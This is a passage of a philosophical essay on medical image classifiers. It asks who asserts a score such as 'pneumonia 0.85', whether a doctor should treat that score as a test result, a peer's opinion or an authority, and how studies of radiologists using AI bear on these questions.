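Even if a classifier asserts nothing, someone may use it to assert something. When a press officer announces that a hospital is closing a ward, the hospital has made a claim, whatever the press officer thinks. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, in which one party, the principal, makes a claim through another party's words or a device's outputs. The output "Pneumonia 0.85" has at least three possible principals: the company that made the program, the hospital that bought it, and the doctor who signs the patient's report.

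### What the principal has to do

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) divides the authorship of machine speech in two. The machine supplies the content and form. The force, which makes the words a claim or a promise, traces back to a person or a company, or to nobody. He compares the machine to Lisa, an eight-year-old whose father, Bart, sends her to the shop for wholewheat flour. Lisa picks the bag and does the talking, but Bart is the person to ask why the family bought that flour.

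Nickel's account requires Bart to have very little in mind. Law or convention can settle whose speech it is, and Nickel thinks they may have to when the stakes are high, because a principal will be tempted to disown its proxy. For example, a company whose automated system sold tickets at yesterday's prices might claim that the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. Nickel suggests assigning responsibility to whoever deploys the system, which for the man's X-ray would be the hospital rather than the maker.

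It is less clear that a classifier is sophisticated enough to play Lisa's part. Nickel excludes thermometers, because a designer who knows the temperature can predict the reading, and also a sign that counts customers and tells each driver his number in the count. He includes route planners, which can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that no engineer considered. A classifier is like the route planner in that nobody could work out 0.85 by looking at the man's X-ray. But it is also like the sign, since it only fills a gap in someone else's wording. If the sign is the better comparison, the program contributes less to the message and people more, which hardly weakens the case for a human principal.

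Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, also require that what the proxy says fall within the principal's existing commitments. If a state taxes everyone's income at 6%, it is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, even if nobody in the tax office has heard of her. A tax collector who writes to her makes that demand on the state's behalf. Green and Michel also imagine a system that automatically sends letters to drivers its cameras catch speeding. They doubt that the system itself asserts anything, because it is too simple to have objectives. They attribute assertion instead to imaginary police robots that watch the traffic, question drivers and use some discretion. A classifier is much closer to the letter system, though a town can presumably still demand a fine by automatic letter.

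Butlin and Viebahn also accept that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions. According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy. One reads out a script and is only a conduit, while the other has some freedom to decide what to say for the principal. The freer proxy makes her own claims about what the principal believes, so she must have a mind and be open to sanction. A classifier can't be that kind of proxy. It isn't a conduit either, because a conduit passes on a message that the principal composed, and nobody composed the man's 0.85.

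Arora's 2024 version is more permissive. As Williams and Bayne describe it, the principal must have endorsed the machine's outputs in advance, and even talking clocks and thermometers can then make proxy assertions. They object that this underrates advanced chatbots. The result is more natural for a classifier, but it makes the proxy view less informative. If every thermometer reading is an assertion by the people behind the device, then calling the 0.85 a proxy assertion doesn't distinguish it from an ordinary measurement.

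### A patient the maker has never met

It seems odd to say that the classifier's maker told the doctor that the man with the cough probably has pneumonia. The company has never heard of him, its engineers fixed the weights before he fell ill, and none of them has seen his score.

A person can make an assertion about a case they know nothing about. Suppose a family doctor signs a stack of blank sick notes, and her receptionist later fills one in with a patient's name and "unfit for work". The note is the doctor's statement even though she has never thought about this patient, and she would have trouble convincing his employer that it wasn't. Signing blank notes is also disgraceful practice, because she vouches in advance for whatever someone might write. A device's maker could likewise endorse all its outputs in advance, but few companies would want to.

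A printed railway timetable is a better analogy. The railway states that a train leaves at 8.10 every weekday, and a passenger on a Tuesday can work out that there is one that day. Green and Michel make a similar point about conditional assertions. Suppose someone asserts in October 2020 that if Biden wins the election, he will tackle the pandemic. Once he has won, she is committed to the claim that he will tackle it, although she never asserted that outright. Similarly, a maker that asserts "whenever the program returns 0.85, the patient has an 85% chance of pneumonia" is committed to a claim about every patient who gets that score.

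Makers seldom assert that each output is the patient's actual chance of having the condition. They usually publish results for a test group, such as the share of cases that the program found. Unlike a tax rate, which determines what each person owes, an average over a test group doesn't determine one patient's chance.

The spokesperson comparison helps explain how someone could be answerable for a number that nobody wrote in advance. A hospital answers for what its press officer says, even if she chose the words on the spot. But it picked her because she understands its position, and Green and Michel, following Nickel, think there is little point in using a proxy who can't represent what the principal wants to say. A press officer can also notice that a question is outside her remit. If a hospital runs a child's X-ray through a classifier that is meant for adults and doesn't check age, it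 will return a score as usual. The maker could then fairly deny having said anything about children.

Cases of dishonesty give some support to the view that makers speak through the device. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. Similarly, if the maker of a classifier secretly raised every pneumonia score because it also sold antibiotics, the man's doctor might well say that the company had lied to her about him. But a butcher with a rigged scale cheats his customers without necessarily asserting anything. Green and Michel discuss the Volkswagens designed to mask their emissions during tests, and don't claim that the cars lied. So the classifier example shows that a maker can deceive a doctor about a patient it has never met, but not that it asserts anything about the patient.

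### Three claims

The difficulty shrinks if the three parties are making different claims.

| Who | What they claim | Do clear lungs show it was false? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | The program performs this well on patients like those in its tests | No |
| The hospital | The program is fit to use on patients here | No |
| The clinician | This man has pneumonia, or probably has it | Yes for "has"; arguably not for "probably has" |

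The hospital's claim is easy to overlook because nobody may have written it down. Managers who switch the program on in the emergency department imply that it works well enough for emergency patients. If they also choose the threshold for moving scans up the queue, an "urgent" flag is closer to being the hospital's own statement than the underlying score is.

The clinician's claim comes later, when she signs the report. Jülich allows that a machine's output can be a proxy assertion if people authorise or adopt it, and a doctor who signs a report containing the output is in a position to adopt it. If she writes "AI score for pneumonia 0.85", she claims only that the program returned this number, whereas if she writes "pneumonia", she is giving her own diagnosis, even if the number persuaded her. If the hospital's software pastes the score into every report above the signature, it may be unclear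 whether she has adopted the score or simply left it in.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief only if a person vouches for them. They mention designers, manufacturers and regulators as people who might want to do so. They also warn that it may be unjust to hold someone to a claim she could not stand behind, for instance because she has no idea how the machine produced it. A radiologist can stand behind "pneumonia" because she can look at the X-ray herself, but she would find it much harder to stand behind "0.85", since she probably can't see anything in the picture that makes it 0.85 rather than 0.75.

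Sparrow and Flenady don't always require an explanation of how the machine works. It may be enough that someone whose judgement her peers respect has seen the machine work reliably over time. A department that checks last year's scores against what its patients turned out to have is therefore better placed than the radiologist on duty to vouch for the score.

### What makers say and what US law asks

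Makers mostly describe their products in a way that fits this division. They do so formally in the intended-use statement they submit to the regulator. Transpara's maker describes the program as an aid for doctors reading mammograms, with scores that indicate the likelihood that cancer is present, and adds that doctors should not base decisions about a patient solely on its analysis. The maker of HealthPNX, which flags chest X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax, claims less. It says the program is meant to help prioritise cases and that its results are not intended to be used alone for clinical decisions.

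Transpara's maker has at least claimed that women with higher scores are more likely to have cancer, and the warning against relying on the score alone doesn't withdraw that claim. Similarly, a doctor who says "I think it's cancer, but get a second opinion" has still said what she thinks. The maker's claim is about women in general, and each patient's doctor has to apply it to her case.

US law regulates image classifiers as medical devices whatever form their output takes. Congress has exempted decision-support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets them. The first criterion excludes any software meant to process or analyse a medical image. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute therefore expected the January 6 version of the guidance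 to change little for traditional radiology AI, as quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*.

The FDA can treat two programs differently even if they print the same sentence about a patient's lungs, because its rule depends on what the software takes as input. In one of the agency's examples, software takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, which a professional should review and finalise. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against this software. If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains a focus of the agency's oversight. The difference makes some sense in terms of proxy assertion, since a radiologist has already asserted the findings in the first case and nobody has in the second.

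To meet the third criterion, software has to offer recommendations that "enhance, inform and/or influence" a professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. In its slides on the guidance, the FDA rules out any "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive", although the guidance itself is lenient where only one option is clinically appropriate. The 2022 guidance denied the exemption to software that produced a risk probability or score, and the new text drops that language, according to *FDA loosens the reins*, a note by the law firm McDermott. The FDA now says it would not enforce the device rules against, for example, a program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would still oversee a program that used the same data to predict an event within the next 24 hours, presumably because a doctor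 has less time to question the prediction.

The agency no longer treats a number as automatically disqualifying. The remaining criterion is whether the maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. When she reviews that basis and agrees with the recommendation, the claim about the patient is hers. The guidance is not binding and was not meant to settle who asserts what.

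### Results that no clinician reads

Some devices are meant to work without anyone reading the image. LumineticsCore, first sold as IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. US regulators authorised it in April 2018 for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. An assistant in a family doctor's office takes the photographs, and if they are good enough, the program returns either "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" or "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months".

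Each result consists of an unqualified statement and an instruction, with no probability. "Detected" implies that the disease is present. In the 819-patient study that supported the authorisation, the program correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it. At those rates, if 250 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, the program will correctly report it in about 219 of them and miss it in about 31. It will also wrongly report it in about 79 of the other 750. Roughly a quarter of the positive results are then false as statements, though "refer" may be reasonable advice for every patient who tests positive.

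Nobody at the clinic has to make the diagnosis independently. The family doctor may not be able to judge a retinal photograph, which is a large part of the device's appeal. She can pass the result on without adopting it as her own reading. She then doesn't make the claim that the table lists for the clinician, and the maker is the most natural candidate for who is asserting the diagnosis instead.

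The company has accepted part of that role. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, and two co-authors argued in 2020 that the creators of autonomous AI should assume liability for harm caused by its diagnostic output, provided that the clinic used the device properly and for its authorised purpose. The company has also carried malpractice insurance, as doctors do. The American Medical Association had said in 2019 that developers of such systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis.

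The company comes fairly close to the blanket endorsement that a proxy assertion needs, because it sells the device as a source of diagnoses, lets it report results as unqualified statements, and accepts liability for them much as a doctor would. Accepting liability would not be enough by itself, since an insurer pays for other people's mistakes without asserting anything. A maker that tells doctors not to rely on its scores alone has endorsed much less.

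LumineticsCore is no longer the only autonomous device. US regulators authorised EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, both for diabetic retinopathy. In Europe, DERM, which assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions, was certified for autonomous use in 2025. ChestLink was certified there in 2022 to issue reports on chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality, leaving the rest to radiologists. It would presumably send the man's X-ray to a radiologist, so its maker would never tell him that he has pneumonia, and would only tell other patients that their X-rays are normal.

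### Holding the system itself to its word

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Guido Löhr objects that the proxy view can't explain how people deal with advanced chatbots. He imagines Alexa 2.0, an assistant that keeps learning in its owner's home. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But if Alexa wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon to that claim, because the company sold her a device that needs time to learn and has no control over the particular sentence. She can make sense of the exchange only by holding Alexa itself to what it said, although Alexa seems incapable of being responsible. Löhr would rather widen the notion of responsibility to cover such systems than conclude that they don't speak.

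The weather example is debatable, since people do blame a broadcaster for a bad forecast. In any case, Löhr's argument relies on the device conversing and continuing to learn after it is sold, and the man's classifier does neither. The maker can't foresee the man's 0.85, but it can test the finished program on thousands of images and estimate how often such scores are wrong. Löhr grants that the proxy model suits simpler assistants such as Siri and the present Alexa. He adds that ordering through them need not involve any speech act, any more than clicking "order" on a website does. A classifier that displays a score is simpler still. Doctors who complain that "the AI got it wrong" need not be holding it responsible, since people say the same about bathroom scales.

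Löhr's point that speakers owe something to their particular hearers applies here too. Suppose a clinic hands a woman with diabetes a sheet with a "negative" result, and she later loses much of her sight because the program missed the disease. She will probably tell the clinic, "You told me I was fine." The clinic can answer that it relied on the company. The company may have agreed to cover the clinic's losses, but that agreement is with the clinic, and nobody from the company has ever spoken to her.

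Treating the program as a speaker wouldn't help her. The company could help more by putting its name on the result, stating there that it stands behind the finding, and giving patients someone to call.

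## Reading an instrument or hearing an opinion

Many philosophers distinguish reading an instrument from accepting testimony. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) explains the distinction with two cases. Sam takes his daughter's temperature, and the thermometer shows 38.2 °C. He then asks Penny whether the clinic is open, and she says it is. The thermometer's makers may vouch for the device in general, but on this view Sam alone is responsible for believing that his daughter's temperature is 38.2 °C. Penny gives him her personal assurance, so he can complain to her if the clinic turns out to be shut.

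A doctor who sees "pneumonia 0.85" has to decide whether it is more like an instrument reading or an opinion, even if nobody has settled who asserts it. Her decision can change her own estimate of the probability that the patient has pneumonia.

### Thermometers and witnesses

Some epistemologists think a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Sanford Goldberg applies this idea to testimony. Gerken explains in *Critical study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* that for Goldberg the relevant process includes the speaker's thinking as well as the hearer's. Suppose two doctors each accept a colleague's report of pneumonia, for equally good reasons, but one colleague studied the X-ray and the other guessed. On Goldberg's view, the belief of the doctor whose colleague guessed is less well justified, although she did nothing differently.

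In *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, Goldberg refuses to extend the process in this way to a mere mechanism such as a clock. On his view, how well placed someone is when she relies on a thermometer depends only on her own grounds for doing so, such as its track record or its manufacturer's reputation. By this standard, the doctor needs her own grounds for relying on the classifier. According to Freiman and Miller, Goldberg later accepted that the norms makers follow give users legitimate expectations of their instruments. A hospital could then reasonably expect a maker to have tested its program properly, much as a doctor expects a colleague to have looked at the film.

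Ernest Sosa takes nearly the opposite view. Freiman (2023) explains in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* that Sosa treats learning from testimony as a case of learning from instruments, with language as the instrument. People can't look into one another's minds, so they rely on speech, as they rely on gauges to learn what is in a tank. A record of being right justifies relying on an instrument. If Sosa is correct, a radiologist who says "85%" and a program that returns 0.85 deserve the same weight, provided their records are equally good and they had the same evidence.

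Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, so testimony in general isn't reliable enough for Sosa's purposes. That seems too quick, because a radiologist reporting on X-rays can be very reliable even if people in general are not. Their better objection is that people have to make instruments reliable and keep them that way, whereas Sosa writes as if instruments simply are reliable. Early thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists used theories about where the differences came from to adjust the thermometers until they agreed as closely as possible. Classifiers need similar attention, since a new scanner can spoil their calibration. So a doctor who reads a classifier's score as she reads a thermometer still depends on other people, including whoever last checked the program against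 her hospital's patients.

Goldberg can still reply that nobody vouches for the particular reading. Freiman and Miller answer with a story about Constable Azoulay, who wonders how his wife Betty is. He asks a paperboy, and the question passes through a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour to Betty, whose answer, "I'm fine", comes back the same way. The paperboy is responsible only for passing the message on accurately, yet what he tells the constable is surely testimony. But Betty, at the end of the chain, vouches for what she says. Nobody does that for the man's 0.85, because the radiologists who wrote the training reports vouched for findings in other patients.

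Freiman and Miller propose a middle category, quasi-testimony. A machine's output is quasi-testimony if its designers made it seem enough like human testimony to the user, and if it conforms to a norm borrowed from, or similar to, the one that governs human testimony in that setting. The "quasi" marks several differences. Machines don't speak playfully, they work only in the contexts their designers planned for, and they lack the moral worth of a human speaker. They also make different mistakes, since a small fault in the input can cause a large error in the output. This is probably the most useful difference for a doctor to know about. She has some idea of the mistakes a tired colleague makes, but a classifier can diagnose pneumonia from a metal marker in the corner of the film, which no colleague would do.

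A drafted sentence about the man's right lung resembles testimony far more than a bare "0.85" does. Freiman draws a similar line in a later paper, where he counts a fuel gauge, or a display showing "50 degrees", as an instrument and introduces the term "technology-based belief" for what people learn from machines that produce natural language. Yet the same network can feed both kinds of display. The middle category describes how an output seems to its reader, but gives her little help in deciding how much weight to give it.

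### Reliance, trust and authority

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He illustrates the difference with two cases. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at 9 a.m. every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do it again but does not trust her. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, trusts Dr Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years, to help him.

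Philosophers explain the difference between trust and reliance in several ways. Some say that trusting people involves counting on their goodwill, or believing that they consider your interests because those interests are yours. Others say that it involves thinking they ought to do what you expect of them. Hatherley argues that AI can't be trusted on any of these accounts, since a program has no motives and nobody can sensibly blame it. He thinks this will matter little if AI remains a tool like a stethoscope, because patients will still trust the doctor who interprets its output. But if programs outperform doctors and doctors have to defer to them, patients will depend on something that can't care about them.

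Nickel replies that one kind of trust does fit machines. A clinician trusts an application, in his sense, when she gives it discretionary authority, which means letting it settle a question she would otherwise have judged herself. She does so partly because she predicts that it will perform well and partly because that is its purpose. The people who built and installed the program, rather than the program itself, have obligations to her because they invited her to hand over part of her judgement. Nickel compares them to couriers who bring parcels to someone stuck at home, who may come to trust them without ever seeing their faces.

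Hatherley could accept most of this and call it trust in people, and Nickel leaves room for that reading. Nickel's account is more helpful in practice because he asks which question the clinician is handing over and whether she has properly limited the handover. "What does this image suggest?" is a much narrower question than "Does this man have pneumonia?", and an image-only classifier may deserve authority over the first without deserving any over the second.

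Some philosophers define authority more strongly. On Linda Zagzebski's account, accepting someone as an epistemic authority means replacing one's own belief with that person's. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, start instead from Dylan Popowicz's view that a doctor's authority comes from the practice of medicine. On this view, doctors know how to investigate illness, so they can help patients see what counts as a good reason for accepting a treatment. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that medicine looks for causes, while machine learning looks for correlations that hold in particular data. They conclude that AI belongs among the doctor's tools until medicine changes its aims.

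Alex London points out that doctors also act without knowing causes. Lithium, for example, steadies many patients' moods, and nobody fully understands why. Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medicine keeps trying to close such gaps, and that accepting a result merely because it works is a practical decision, not a reason to think it true. That answer is less convincing for diagnosis. Whether the man has pneumonia is a question of fact, and a correlation that holds among patients like him is evidence about it. Knowing causes still helps doctors foresee when a correlation will fail. Someone who knows that a pneumothorax score depends on chest drains will expect it to miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

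Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, grants that careful testing can justify a doctor in thinking that a program is right. But when she and a patient decide on treatment together, she may also owe the patient an explanation. If a program recommends removing both of a woman's breasts, the woman will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, and the program's accuracy doesn't explain that. A course of antibiotics for the man with the cough probably calls for much less explanation.

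### Three ways to combine 0.30 with 0.85

Suppose the doctor has heard the man's history and examined him, but hasn't looked at his X-ray. She puts the chance of pneumonia at 0.30. The classifier then returns 0.85. Its scores are well calibrated for its training set, in which half the images came from patients with pneumonia.

If she treats the score as a test result, she starts from her own odds, 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. As in the correction for prevalence, a score of 0.85 from such a collection multiplies the odds by 5.67:

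0.43 × 5.67 = 2.43, and 2.43 / (1 + 2.43) = 0.71

If she treats the classifier as a peer, she may give its opinion the same weight as her own. The simplest way is to take the average:

(0.30 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.575

If she treats it as an authority, she replaces her own figure with 0.85. The chance that something other than pneumonia explains his cough is then 15%, compared with 29% on the first method and over 42% on the second. That could well affect whether she orders a CT scan.

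Other scores bring out the difference more sharply. Her own estimate is 0.30 in every row.

| Score | As a test result | As a peer's opinion | As an authority's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.575 | 0.85 |

In a collection where half the patients have pneumonia, a score of 0.50 means that the image gave no information. A doctor who already put the chance of pneumonia at 0.30 should then stay there, but averaging her estimate with the score would move her to 0.40. A score of 0.30 is evidence against pneumonia, even though it matches her estimate, because the image lowered the chance from 0.50.

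The first method is right for this doctor if the history she took and the score are independent given whether the man has pneumonia. That means patients with histories like his must get high scores as often as other patients do, both among those who have pneumonia and among those who don't. Suppose 34% of all patients with pneumonia and 6% of all those without it score about 0.85. Dividing 34 by 6 gives the multiplier of 5.67. But other chest infections also cause coughs and fevers, and some of them cloud the lungs. If 12% of patients *with his symptoms* but without pneumonia score about 0.85, and the figure for those with his symptoms and pneumonia stays at 34%, the multiplier is only 2.83 and her result should be 0.55.

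The assumption fails more badly if she has already seen the X-ray. Suppose a radiologist also starts at 0.30, then goes up to 0.71 after noticing a white patch over the lower right lung. She then sees the network's score of 0.85. If she multiplies her odds by 5.67 again, she reaches 0.93. But if the network responded only to the same patch, the score gives her no new evidence and she should stay at 0.71. The right answer is usually somewhere in between, depending on how much the network detects that she missed. A heat map may not help her work that out, because it shows only a location and, as Holm notes, people tend to assume it marks the feature they had noticed themselves.

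Averaging makes sense when two radiologists with equally good records read the same history and the same film and still differ. They have the same evidence, so their disagreement comes mostly from ordinary inconsistency in human judgement, which an average partly smooths out. Multiplying would count the same film twice. The doctor and the image-only classifier are in a different position because each has evidence that the other lacks.

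She should defer if the program has all her evidence and makes better use of it. A model might qualify if it received the man's history as well as his X-ray, and if its scores matched outcomes among patients like hers. If she deferred to the image-only classifier, she would replace what she learned at the bedside with the 50% prevalence of a collection he doesn't belong to.

All of this applies whether or not a mind produced the 0.85. If a colleague had seen only the film and said "in a group where half have pneumonia, I'd put this one at 85%", the doctor should multiply in the same way. Sosa is right to that extent. But the doctor can ask her colleague what the figure takes into account, whereas with the classifier she has to find out from the maker's documents or from someone at the hospital who has tested it.

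### When doctor and program differ

Many hospitals ask a second doctor to check difficult diagnoses, and some people have suggested giving that job to AI. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel propose that the doctor make her diagnosis first. If the program confirms it, she may proceed, and if the program's diagnosis conflicts with hers, another doctor decides between them. They propose this rule because a doctor who gives a second opinion takes on part of the responsibility for the diagnosis, which a program can't do. They expect that some doctors will look at the program's answer first and make their diagnosis match it, so they suggest software that responds only after the doctor has made a diagnosis. That order would also keep the doctor's estimate independent of the program's score.

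The rule is easier to apply to diagnoses than to probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.5, the doctor's 0.30 and the classifier's 0.85 conflict, so she has to call a colleague, even though the two can be combined as evidence into an estimate of 0.71. Estimates of 0.49 and 0.51 would also conflict, while 0.51 and 0.99 would count as agreement.

Agreement can also be less reassuring than the rule implies. Suppose a doctor and a program each give the wrong yes-or-no answer for 10 patients in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only about one patient in 100, and the rule will catch the rest of their errors. If they are wrong about the same ten patients, perhaps because the same faint shadows mislead both, the rule will catch none.

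Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) also make this criticism in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, citing Rosenbacke and colleagues' work on "false confirmation". They also criticise the two main alternatives, deferring to the program and letting the doctor overrule it. In their example, Dr Parker has a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding in the gut. An imaginary program, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker would rather give none and watch the patient closely.

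Those who favour deference, such as Bjerring and Busch, argue that a doctor should align her verdict with a source she knows to be more accurate. Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often exaggerate how accurate these programs are. Dr Parker also has evidence that PE-TER lacks, including the patient's appearance and fears about the drug. Guidelines that let humans overrule AI err in the other direction, because they seldom specify when a doctor should do so. Pozzi and colleagues cite the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers as a warning, since five people were seriously injured there when staff overrode a computerised safety system. Calling in another doctor takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and that doctor may favour yet another treatment.

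They recommend finding out where the difference comes from, which may be different evidence, different weights given to the same evidence, or different views of which risks are worth taking. Dr Parker might then prescribe a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the program had suggested at first. This is sensible advice, but a compromise between two treatments isn't always safer than either, and she can't tell from PE-TER's recommendation whether it reflects a higher estimate of the danger from the clot or a lower estimate of the danger from bleeding.

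Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, ask when such a conflict counts as a disagreement. They describe three patients whom a doctor assesses for breast cancer with the help of a program. With the first, the doctor copies down the wrong treatment history, so her mistake causes the conflict. With the second, the program malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a woman with no symptoms. With the third, the doctor finds no cancer and the program reports an early one. Neither has obviously gone wrong, and the doctor can see how the program might have reached its result. Kempt et al. call only this third conflict a meaningful disagreement. They say that people don't disagree with a parrot, and that much the same is true of a program whose output nobody can connect with any evidence.

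Kempt and colleagues think the doctor should make the final decision and have what they call a "prerogative to be wrong". She still needs a reason to reject the program's diagnosis, as she would to reject another doctor's.

Their condition makes disagreement depend on what the doctor can understand, and requires only that the program produce an output she can interpret as an assessment of evidence. Conflict clearly doesn't require two parties who each claim something, though disagreement might. If one thermometer shows 37 °C and another shows 39 °C for the same boy at the same moment, at least one is wrong, although neither has claimed anything. Pozzi and colleagues use "disagreement" in roughly this weaker sense, for any gap between the program's output and the doctor's preferred course, and they concede that the word may make the program sound too human.

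The philosophical debate about peer disagreement concerns cases in which both sides can reconsider. When two radiologists learn that they differ, each has a reason to reconsider and can ask the other what she saw. A classifier that returns 0.85 for a scan will return the same figure however many doctors give lower ones, so only the doctors can reconsider. A doctor whose own figure is 0.30 doesn't even face the kind of conflict that arises when two thermometers give different readings of the same temperature. Her figure and the classifier's concern different groups and rest on different evidence, so both can be correct, and she has two pieces of evidence to combine. If an autonomous device reported "detected" and its maker stood behind the diagnosis, a doctor who thought the patient healthy would be disagreeing with the company.

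### What radiologists do with the score

The best evidence on how radiologists combine a program's probabilities with their own comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists through companies that provide remote reading and gave them chest X-rays of past patients. Depending on the condition, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with a program's probability for each disease, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's reasons for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both the probabilities and the history. The program was trained on about 250,000 labelled X-rays.

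Every radiologist worked under all four conditions. In one version of the experiment, each read the same patients' cases four times, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier readings. The team judged accuracy against the combined assessments of five experienced chest specialists, because most chest diseases have no definitive test.

The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' own towards them but did not improve their accuracy on average. Accuracy rose when the program's probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and fell when they were intermediate. Seeing them also helped radiologists who were uncertain but harmed the accuracy of those who were confident. The clinical history did improve the radiologists' accuracy, which is a good reason not to let an image-only program replace a doctor's judgement of the whole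 patient.

Someone who combines evidence correctly cannot do worse on average by receiving more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the errors that best explained the results, and found two. The radiologists gave the program's probabilities too little weight relative to their own information, an error the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the program's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

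These errors don't cancel out. Suppose the radiologist who reached 0.71 after seeing the white patch gives the program's 0.85 only half its proper weight, multiplying her odds by the square root of 5.67, or 2.38. Her odds rise from 2.43 to 5.78, and her probability rises to 0.85. If the network responded only to the patch she had already seen, her probability should have stayed at 0.71. Neglecting this overlap is what can make the program's help harmful. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone would still leave doctors better off with the program than without it, because they would move in the right direction but not far enough.

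The team then worked out who should read which cases, weighing accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time. For most cases the best choice was either the program alone or a radiologist who didn't see its output. Having a radiologist use the program's output was rarely best, though it would be far more often if radiologists correctly combined that output with their own judgment. This casts doubt on any rule that has a doctor and a program look at every patient together, and on the common assurance that AI will only assist.

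The result has limits. Accuracy here means agreement with five specialists, and a program that learned from radiologists' reports may do better by that standard than against the patients' real diagnoses. One of the trial's registrations, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023), gives its dates as January to May 2022, and radiologists who now use such programs every day may have since learned when to discount them.

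Evidence from routine practice also suggests that doctors often reject a program's advice. In a large German study of breast screening that Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, the software alerted radiologists when they had marked a mammogram as normal but it had rated it highly suspicious. It issued these alerts for nearly 4,000 women. The radiologists changed their assessment in about a quarter of these cases, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. Without later follow-up, nobody can tell how many of the dismissed alerts were also correct. The emergency doctors whom Cırıl and colleagues tested were much more willing to change their minds, but every annotation they saw was correct, so neither study shows how well doctors tell good advice from bad.

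Over-reliance may also show when doctors work without the program. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four centres in Poland where doctors had begun to use AI to spot polyps during colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If regular use does weaken unaided judgement, and the same happens with X-rays, doctors will gradually have less judgement of their own to combine with the score.

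## Who answers for a wrong number

Suppose the doctor treats the man with the cough for pneumonia because his X-ray scored 0.85, but he has a tumour that nobody finds for another four months. His family will want to know who made the mistake, and someone at the hospital will probably say the AI did. In *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis to an AI diagnostic system?* (2022), Dina Babushkina argues that this answer is never right, because a program that is merely a tool can't make a mistake, and a misdiagnosis wouldn't be the program's mistake even if it were more than a tool.

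### Errors and mistakes

Babushkina calls any gap between a result and the truth an error. A blood pressure monitor with a flat battery produces errors. A mistake, in her sense, is a failure that someone owns, because it came from what she believed, overlooked or misapplied. Babushkina sets three conditions for it:

1. The agent aims at a correct judgement and misses.
2. The agent is able to depart from the path that guarantees a correct result.
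3. The agent is at liberty to depart from the path laid down in advance.

Babushkina thinks that tools err but never make mistakes, because they meet none of the conditions for making one. One condition is the aim of getting it right. If a man leaves his wallet at home and accuses an acquaintance of stealing it, he is mistaken only if he had that aim. If he knew where the wallet was, he was lying. Another condition is the ability to depart from a path, which a hamster in a wheel lacks because it can't turn left or right. There is also a liberty condition, which excuses the accuser if a hypnotist planted the idea of the theft in his head.

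A classifier doesn't aim at the truth in the sense Babushkina needs, which requires an agent to care about the truth or at least intend to reach it. It aims at the truth only in the weaker sense of having the function of being right, and so does a watch. When a watch runs ten minutes slow and its owner misses a train, people don't say the watch was mistaken about the time.

The condition about a guaranteed path is harder to defend. A trained network resembles the hamster in that it can only carry out the arithmetic its weights specify, but that arithmetic doesn't guarantee a correct score, and the network still returns high scores for healthy people. Radiologists have no guaranteed path either, since early pneumonia doesn't always show on an X-ray. Read literally, the condition would mean that no radiologist could be mistaken about such a case.

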